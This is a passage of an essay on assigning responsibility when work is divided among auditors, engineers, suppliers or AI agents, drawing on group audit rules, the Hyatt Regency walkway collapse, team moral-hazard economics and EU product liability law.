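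Before she accepts the job, she must judge whether she can expect to get enough evidence about the whole group of companies. If the client's managers restrict her access so much that she could not form an opinion, she must turn down a new client or withdraw from an existing one. If the law forbids her to do either, she does what work she can and states publicly that she cannot give an opinion.

Before relying on another firm, the partner has to confirm that its auditors understand the ethical rules, are independent of the client, have enough skill and time, and will cooperate. If they are not independent, or if she has serious concerns about them, the lead firm must get the evidence without them. The lead firm also directs and supervises the other auditors and reviews their work, paying particular attention to areas where errors are likely or a lot depends on judgement. After receiving their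 findings, it decides whether it needs to read more of their working papers or order more tests.

The lead firm must tell the other auditors what it knows about dealings between related companies and about any threat to the group's survival. The other auditors must report what the lead firm requested and anything else they think may matter to the group audit. Under a similar duty, the model instance that read the council's transport report would have mentioned the new hospital, even though nobody had asked about it.

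Several of the lead firm's duties address faults that no part contains.

| Fault in divided work | What the lead firm must do |
|---|---|
| The parts use different assumptions | Check the adjustments for subsidiaries with different accounting policies or year-ends |
| A part is missing | Check that the group accounts include every subsidiary they should |
| The parts are acceptable separately but not together | Set a lower error limit for each subsidiary than for the group |
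| The wrong version of a part reaches the whole | Confirm that the figures another firm audited are the ones in the group accounts |

The lower error limit deals with what auditors call aggregation risk. Suppose the lead firm wants to catch errors totalling £1 million. If the auditors of four subsidiaries also looked only for errors of £1 million, each could miss £400,000, and the group accounts would be wrong by £1.6 million. The standard has no formula for how much lower each limit should be, so the lead firm must use its judgement. In the workshop example, the spending limits for the separate parts were too high in the same way.

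The final report doesn't mention the other firms unless the law requires it. When the law does, the report must also state that mentioning them does not reduce the lead firm's responsibility.

In the United States, a lead auditor may instead divide responsibility with a second firm under *AS 1206*, a rule from the PCAOB, the body that oversees the auditors of public companies. The lead auditor then names that firm in the public report and gives the share of the company's assets or revenue that the firm audited. In the PCAOB's model wording, the lead auditor also states that its opinion on that part is based "solely" on the other firm's report.

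The second firm must confirm that it is independent, holds a licence and followed US auditing standards. The lead auditor must still make sure someone tests how the company combined the accounts, including dealings between subsidiaries. If the lead auditor can't meet the conditions for dividing responsibility, it must audit the subsidiary itself, limit or withhold its opinion, or withdraw.

Investors can therefore see who answers for each part, and the lead auditor still has duties over how the parts are combined. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022) calls such divisions of responsibility "relatively uncommon". They are possible because a subsidiary has its own books, on which a second firm can give a complete opinion. By contrast, nobody could certify the figure "600 mg" in the medicine leaflet as safe without knowing how the writing instance would use it.

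Even under clear rules, the signatory may not check the work properly. The SEC's *Responsibilities of Lead Auditors to Conduct High-Quality Audits When Involving Other Auditors* describes continuing shortcomings in how lead auditors plan, supervise and evaluate other firms' work. Some lead auditors had relied on affiliated firms that did a substantial part of an audit without being registered with the PCAOB. But because of the rules, the regulator at least knows whom to pursue.

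### The connection that nobody designed

On 17 July 1981, two walkways in the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City fell into a lobby that held at least 1,500 people. The collapse killed 114 of them and injured at least 186. Steel connections had failed. The structural engineer said he had expected the fabricator to design them, and the fabricator thought the engineer already had.

In the Kansas City Hyatt Regency, one walkway hung directly above another. In the original drawings, six steel rods ran down from the roof through both, so each walkway put its weight on the rods separately. The fabricator, Havens Steel, had trouble making this and proposed two sets of rods, one to hang the upper walkway from the roof and another to hang the lower walkway from the upper one. The change doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. Similarly, if two people are hanging on a rope and the lower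 one lets go and holds the upper one's legs, the rope carries the same weight, but the upper person's grip has to support both people. A third walkway nearby, which had its own rods to the roof, did not fall (Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues, 1982, *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse*).

Rechtien (2014), in *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited*, cites an estimate that even the original connections could carry only 60 per cent of what the building code required. Doubling the load would have reduced that to about 30 per cent.

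Daniel Duncan ran the project for the engineering firm G.C.E., and its president, Jack Gillum, put his professional seal on the drawings. By custom, an engineer could leave a connection for the fabricator to design and signal this by how he drew it. Duncan testified that he had meant to do so, but his drawings presented the connections as finished and left out load figures from his preliminary sketches. Havens had engineers who could have designed the connections. Rechtien, an engineer and lawyer, writes that neither side designed them because of the ambiguity, though either could have.

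G.C.E. then missed several chances to find the mistake. When one of its technicians asked about the change in the rods, Duncan said it was "basically the same". When an architect asked whether the new arrangement was sound, Duncan assured him it was, without having done the necessary calculations. G.C.E.'s own procedures required a detailed check of connections like these, but nobody did one. After part of the atrium roof fell during construction, the owner paid G.C.E. to check the design of the whole atrium. Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel, but the firm checked only the steel in the roof.

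The state board revoked the licences of both men and the firm, and the Missouri Court of Appeals (1988) upheld its decision in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors*. Under Missouri law, an engineer who sealed any plans for a project became responsible for the *whole* engineering project, unless he attached a signed statement excluding particular documents. Gillum had attached none. The judges held that he could not delegate this duty, so he answered for Duncan's failings and for his own failure to make sure anyone had reviewed the drawings.

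Gillum and Duncan argued that engineers customarily relied on fabricators for such work. The judges replied that a custom can't override a statute. They also pointed out that the fabricator's employees were exempt from licensing. If responsibility had passed to them with the work, the board would have had no power to discipline those responsible.

The court accepted that any one of the errors might have been harmless without the rest, but it didn't need to decide which one brought down the walkways. Because this was a disciplinary case, the engineers' neglect of their duty was enough, and they would have faced discipline even if the walkways had stayed up. For the same reason, the ruling doesn't settle how much Havens contributed to the deaths or who should have paid the victims' families.

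Under both the Missouri statute and the US auditing rule, a signatory can give up responsibility for part of the work only by openly identifying that part, and remains responsible for anything left unclear. The signatory can most easily clear up an ambiguous handoff, and this gives them a strong reason to do it.

### Why a team can't just share the consequences

Contributors could instead share the rewards and losses among themselves, without anyone answering for the whole result. The economist Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) why this gives them too little reason to work well.

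Suppose two people work together, and neither can prove how hard the other worked. Their efforts *a*₁ and *a*₂ produce an output of *a*₁ + *a*₂, and an effort of *a* costs the person who makes it *a*²/2. The pair does best if each chooses an effort of 1, which produces an output of 2 at a total cost of 1, for a net value of 1.

Now suppose they split the output equally. If one of them works a little harder, output rises by the full amount of her extra effort, but her pay rises by only half of it. The cost of a little more effort rises in proportion to the effort she is already making, so she stops at 1/2. Her partner does the same. Output is 1, the total cost is 1/4, and the net value falls to 0.75.

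Holmström proved that no rule can make every member of a team work efficiently if it always divides exactly what the team produces. To make someone work efficiently, an extra £1 of output has to earn that person a full £1, so a team of two would have to pay out £2 for every extra £1 it produced.

His remedy needs an outsider who observes the total output, but she never has to find out who slacked. She pays each person 1 if output reaches 2. If it falls short, she pays them nothing and has to keep whatever they made, because they would otherwise be tempted to share it and ignore the penalty. Once one person has put in an effort of 1, the other gains 0.5 by doing the same (a payment of 1 minus a cost of 0.5) and gets no payment for anything less.

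This arrangement has its own weaknesses. If each person expects the other to do nothing, neither will work, because one person working alone would need an effort of 2, which costs 2, to earn a payment of 1. The outsider also profits when the team falls short. Mukesh Eswaran and Ashok Kotwal pointed out in 1984 that she could secretly pay one member to do slightly less than required. If he stops at 0.9, she keeps the output of 1.9 and can easily compensate him for his lost payment of 1.

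Liability for harm involves the same arithmetic. Suppose two suppliers would each pay half of a £1 million claim, and one of them could prevent the accident by spending £600,000. The spending would be worthwhile overall, but it would save that supplier only £500,000, so the supplier has a financial reason not to do it. Courts can avoid this by making a supplier pay the whole claim if it alone was careless. But then someone has to judge each supplier's conduct, which Holmström's outsider was supposed to make unnecessary.

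His theory fits companies that supply components better than it fits model instances. A company spends money on quality, wants to be paid and can lose a customer. A model instance has no wages to lose, and whether it checks a unit depends on its training and instructions. Developers can train instances on a reward for the team's whole result, but this only changes how later copies behave and doesn't provide a person to question about the present failure. The outsider's payments have to reach the people who set the testing budget.

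The remedy also fails if nobody can judge the output. A customer who can tell only whether a medicine leaflet reads well will pay for leaflets that read well, and the suppliers will have no reason to spend money on getting the dose right. A pharmacist with the official label could make payment depend on the dose being correct. The city's busway should be judged by how well it serves passengers over decades, but the suppliers will have been paid long before anyone knows that.

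### Should the orchestrator's operator pay?

An orchestrator can't pay damages, so proposals to hold it responsible would in practice apply to the company that operates it. That company often chooses the components and sells the result. It may also be the only party that can change how the system splits the task.

*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) examines how US law might treat a person or company that delegates work to AI agents. That person or company could be liable for *negligent selection* if they chose an agent without reasonable care, and for *negligent supervision* if they failed to monitor or control it. Gabison and Xian think negligent supervision is the more likely claim when an AI agent picks other agents for the subtasks, because no person selected them. *Vicarious liability* would make the person or company liable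 for an agent's wrongful act even if they had been careful. It normally covers the acts of employees but not of independent contractors, and it is unclear which of these an AI agent resembles.

Courts could also treat agents as products. An injured person could then sue any company in the supply chain, usually without having to prove carelessness. Supporters argue that the developer can prevent accidents more cheaply than a user, who may be unable to detect or fix a defect. Developers reply that they can't foresee everything customers will do with their agents. Gabison and Xian suggest that contracts could divide the risk between developers and customers, but only after courts or legislators make clear who is liable by default.

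The main objection to making the operator pay for everything is that its suppliers would have little reason to improve. A supplier could skip some tests on a sub-agent, keep the savings and leave the operator to pay any resulting claims. The operator could respond by demanding warranties or lower prices, or by changing suppliers. But it would need to know which component had failed, and the evidence on failure attribution suggests that it often won't.

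In *The Price of Over-Delegation*, Hoshino presents a mathematical model in which a regulator sets developers' share of liability and the developers decide how finely to divide a sequence of work. Each handoff loses some context and makes the result harder to audit. If developers bear only part of these costs, they split the work into more pieces than is best for society. Making them bear the full cost would prevent this, but enforcement is expensive too, so the best share balances the harm from excess splitting against the cost of enforcement. At that share, the remaining loss rises with the square of the enforcement cost, so halving that cost would cut the loss to about a quarter.

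Hoshino offers a theory without data from real systems, and it covers only work done in sequence. Still, it treats the split as a decision someone makes that can harm other people. That supports holding the operator liable for faults such as an unassigned subtask, which no supplier could have corrected. It is less clear that the operator alone should be liable when a supplier's component was badly made.

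### Could the system itself be responsible?

Some researchers think the group is the right thing to examine, rather than its members. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear in a network of specialised agents. They compare such networks to companies and, drawing on List and Pettit, treat both as possible *group agents*, which can have beliefs and aims that differ from those of their members.

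The court found the gardener liable even though all three judges thought otherwise. List and Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that we can hold a group responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can form a judgement about that choice, and controls what it does. If we blamed only the individuals, some of the responsibility might not be assigned to anyone. They also hold that individuals remain responsible for their own part in what the group does.

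This seems to suit the medicine leaflet, where the components' shares of the blame add up to almost nothing. But calling a system a group agent doesn't give it the features that let a company answer for its actions. A company has assets a court can seize and directors a regulator can question, and it usually still exists when someone complains. The instances that wrote the leaflet may have stopped running minutes after they finished.

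The law could require such a system to have insurance or a compensation fund. This would help the patient, but people would still decide how much money to put in and how carefully to design the system. A company could also limit its losses by making a poorly funded system responsible for its riskiest work.

Tomašev and colleagues propose several layers of protection instead of relying on punishing the network: rules for markets in which agents trade services, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. They expect accountability to be hard to track, partly because of the problem of many hands, and they warn that central oversight may be impossible. Agents would work in a controlled environment away from the open internet, and people would check some outputs before they affected the outside world. The layers work best if their failures are mostly uncorrelated, but the studies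 of shared errors among models give reason to doubt this for layers that use similar models as monitors.

Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment*, argue that responsibility belongs to the system throughout its life. They define it roughly as the capacity to pursue the system's goals while staying in agreement with human values, with measurements that let people verify and trace what happened. Making each agent behave well individually isn't enough. For example, self-driving cars given the warning "slow down due to road conditions" might interpret it differently and act inconsistently.

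Hu and colleagues reviewed ten kinds of multi-agent application, from software development to financial trading. They judged that only one, the simulation of societies, fully supported agreement among its agents, and that none had adequate safeguards against attack. They recommend that AI moderators supervise routine behaviour and people handle ethical dilemmas and exceptional cases.

Their engineering argument is good, because local checks do miss faults in the whole. But they use "responsible" to mean that the system behaves well, as in "a responsible driver". Accountability also requires someone who must explain what happened when the system behaves badly. A company could build a system that scores well on all their measures and still have nobody to answer a patient's complaint.

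### When the signatory is only there to take the blame

Naming a human signatory would give the patient someone to question. But the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned in 2019 that such a person can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator with limited control can absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

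One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve had stuck open and was letting out cooling water. A light in the control room went off when the system sent the valve a signal to close, whether or not the valve had closed. The operators thought it had, and they made decisions that worsened the accident. Investigators could point to the operators' errors, but other people had designed the misleading control panel.

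The manager who can't keep up with a thousand leaflets an hour is in a similar position. If she rejected too many, she might lose her job. Punishing her would not improve the next leaflet, because her replacement would have the same few seconds for each one.

Gillum was also blamed for a failure with many causes, but he did not have to review I-beams and drawings at that speed. He could have studied the connections, ordered the calculations, refused to apply his seal or excluded some documents from his responsibility. He was also president of the firm that accepted the fee. An audit partner can likewise demand more evidence or withdraw. These powers make it fair to hold a signatory to a demanding standard, and the signatory must have most of them before signing.

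Executives could misuse Elish's idea by claiming to be victims of a complicated system. Gillum denied that the law made him responsible for the whole project, and the court treated that denial as unprofessional conduct in itself. Responsibility is better judged by whether a person had a realistic chance to inspect the work and stop it than by job title or distance from the mistake.

### Which work can take responsibility with it?

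*Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) offers a way to predict when responsibility can move to a supplier along with the work. It distinguishes the *interface boundary*, where users make requests and software routes tasks, from the *accountability boundary*, where someone keeps the evidence, reviews the result and signs for it. An AI orchestrator makes it easy to send a task to another company, but sending the task doesn't necessarily move the accountability boundary.

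Their theory depends on the cost of verifying an output and on whether responsibility for it can legally or practically pass to someone else.

| Work | Cost of verification | Can responsibility move? | Predicted arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting figures from documents | Low | Yes, for example through a warranty | Buy it as a component |
| Reaching an audit conclusion | High | Mostly not | Keep review and signature together |
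| Preparing a court document | Low to moderate for a draft, high for the filed version | Not for the filed version | Buy help with the draft, keep the filing |

An audit firm could therefore let an outside agent retrieve invoices or flag odd payments, but it would keep control of the evidence and the final judgement. The firm cannot use a conclusion without supporting records, even if the conclusion is correct. Hydari and Muzaffar add that the records should cover the tools and steps used as well as the result, because an AI orchestrator may choose different ones each time it receives the same request.

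Hydari and Muzaffar also introduce the term *rule debt* for company rules that end up in prompts without an owner, tests or a history of changes. The leaflet's orchestrator followed such a rule when it asked for "a number and a unit of mass". A pharmacist might have reviewed that wording in a formal dosing procedure, but in a prompt it could go unnoticed until someone was hurt. They expect the burden to fall mainly on the customer, who still answers for the decisions after the rules have moved into someone else's system.

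Their examples illustrate the theory but do not test it, and some of the classifications are debatable. For example, they say that verifying legal research takes little effort because a user can check the cited cases and the coverage of the sources. A lawyer can check a citation quickly, but may have to repeat much of the research to find out whether the search missed an important case. A supplier's warranty of complete coverage would also be hard to enforce, because the customer may never learn what was missing.

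### When no component is defective

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, number 2024/2853, gives the maker of a product the main responsibility for how its parts work together. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after that date, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. Their laws may be neither stricter nor more lenient than the new directive, except where it lets them choose. For example, states have some freedom to deny manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

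The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires.

Suppose a company sells an app that tells patients how many tablets to take. It licenses one model to look up doses and another to look up tablet strengths, then uses its own orchestrator to combine their answers. The app recommends nine tablets a day instead of three. An injured patient can claim against the company because the app was unsafe, without having to show that either model was defective.

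The supplier of a component is also liable if its component was defective and made the product defective. But it has a defence if the product's defect came from the product's design or from the instructions the product's maker gave the supplier. The supplier of the dose model could argue that the app's answer format had no room for "per day". If a court agreed, the app's maker alone would be liable. This would resemble the Hyatt case, where the engineers were held responsible for a connection that their own drawings had left unclear.

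If both companies are liable, the patient can recover the full amount from either and leave them to settle their shares. In its contract with a small or very small software supplier, the app's maker may have given up its right to recover money from the supplier. In that case the supplier pays nothing towards what the app's maker has paid the patient and has less reason to improve its model, as critics of operator liability fear.

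The directive also reduces the patient's need to trace the fault. Once she has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and the court will presume the product was defective if the company doesn't comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that she has shown to be likely. So a company can't count on missing logs to protect it from liability.

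It is harder to say who must pay if no company sold the combination as a product. A patient might ask a general AI assistant about her tablets, and the assistant might then find a dose agent from one company and a calculator from another. Each is a separate product, and a court would consider how it could foreseeably interact with others. The assistant's maker is the most obvious company to sue, since its software chose the agents and combined their answers. But the patient would have to persuade the court that the assistant itself was defective, and courts have not yet decided such cases under the new rules.

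Written advice raises another difficulty, because the directive's introductory text excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service separate from the printed paper. A report written by AI agents looks rather like that column, but it also comes from software, which does count as a product. The medicine leaflet is an easier case, because a medicine's instructions affect whether the medicine is safe.

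The directive also doesn't cover every kind of loss. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but a city that builds an inadequate busway can't use the directive to recover the money. The city would have to rely on its contract with the supplier or prove carelessness under national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but abandoned the proposal in 2025.
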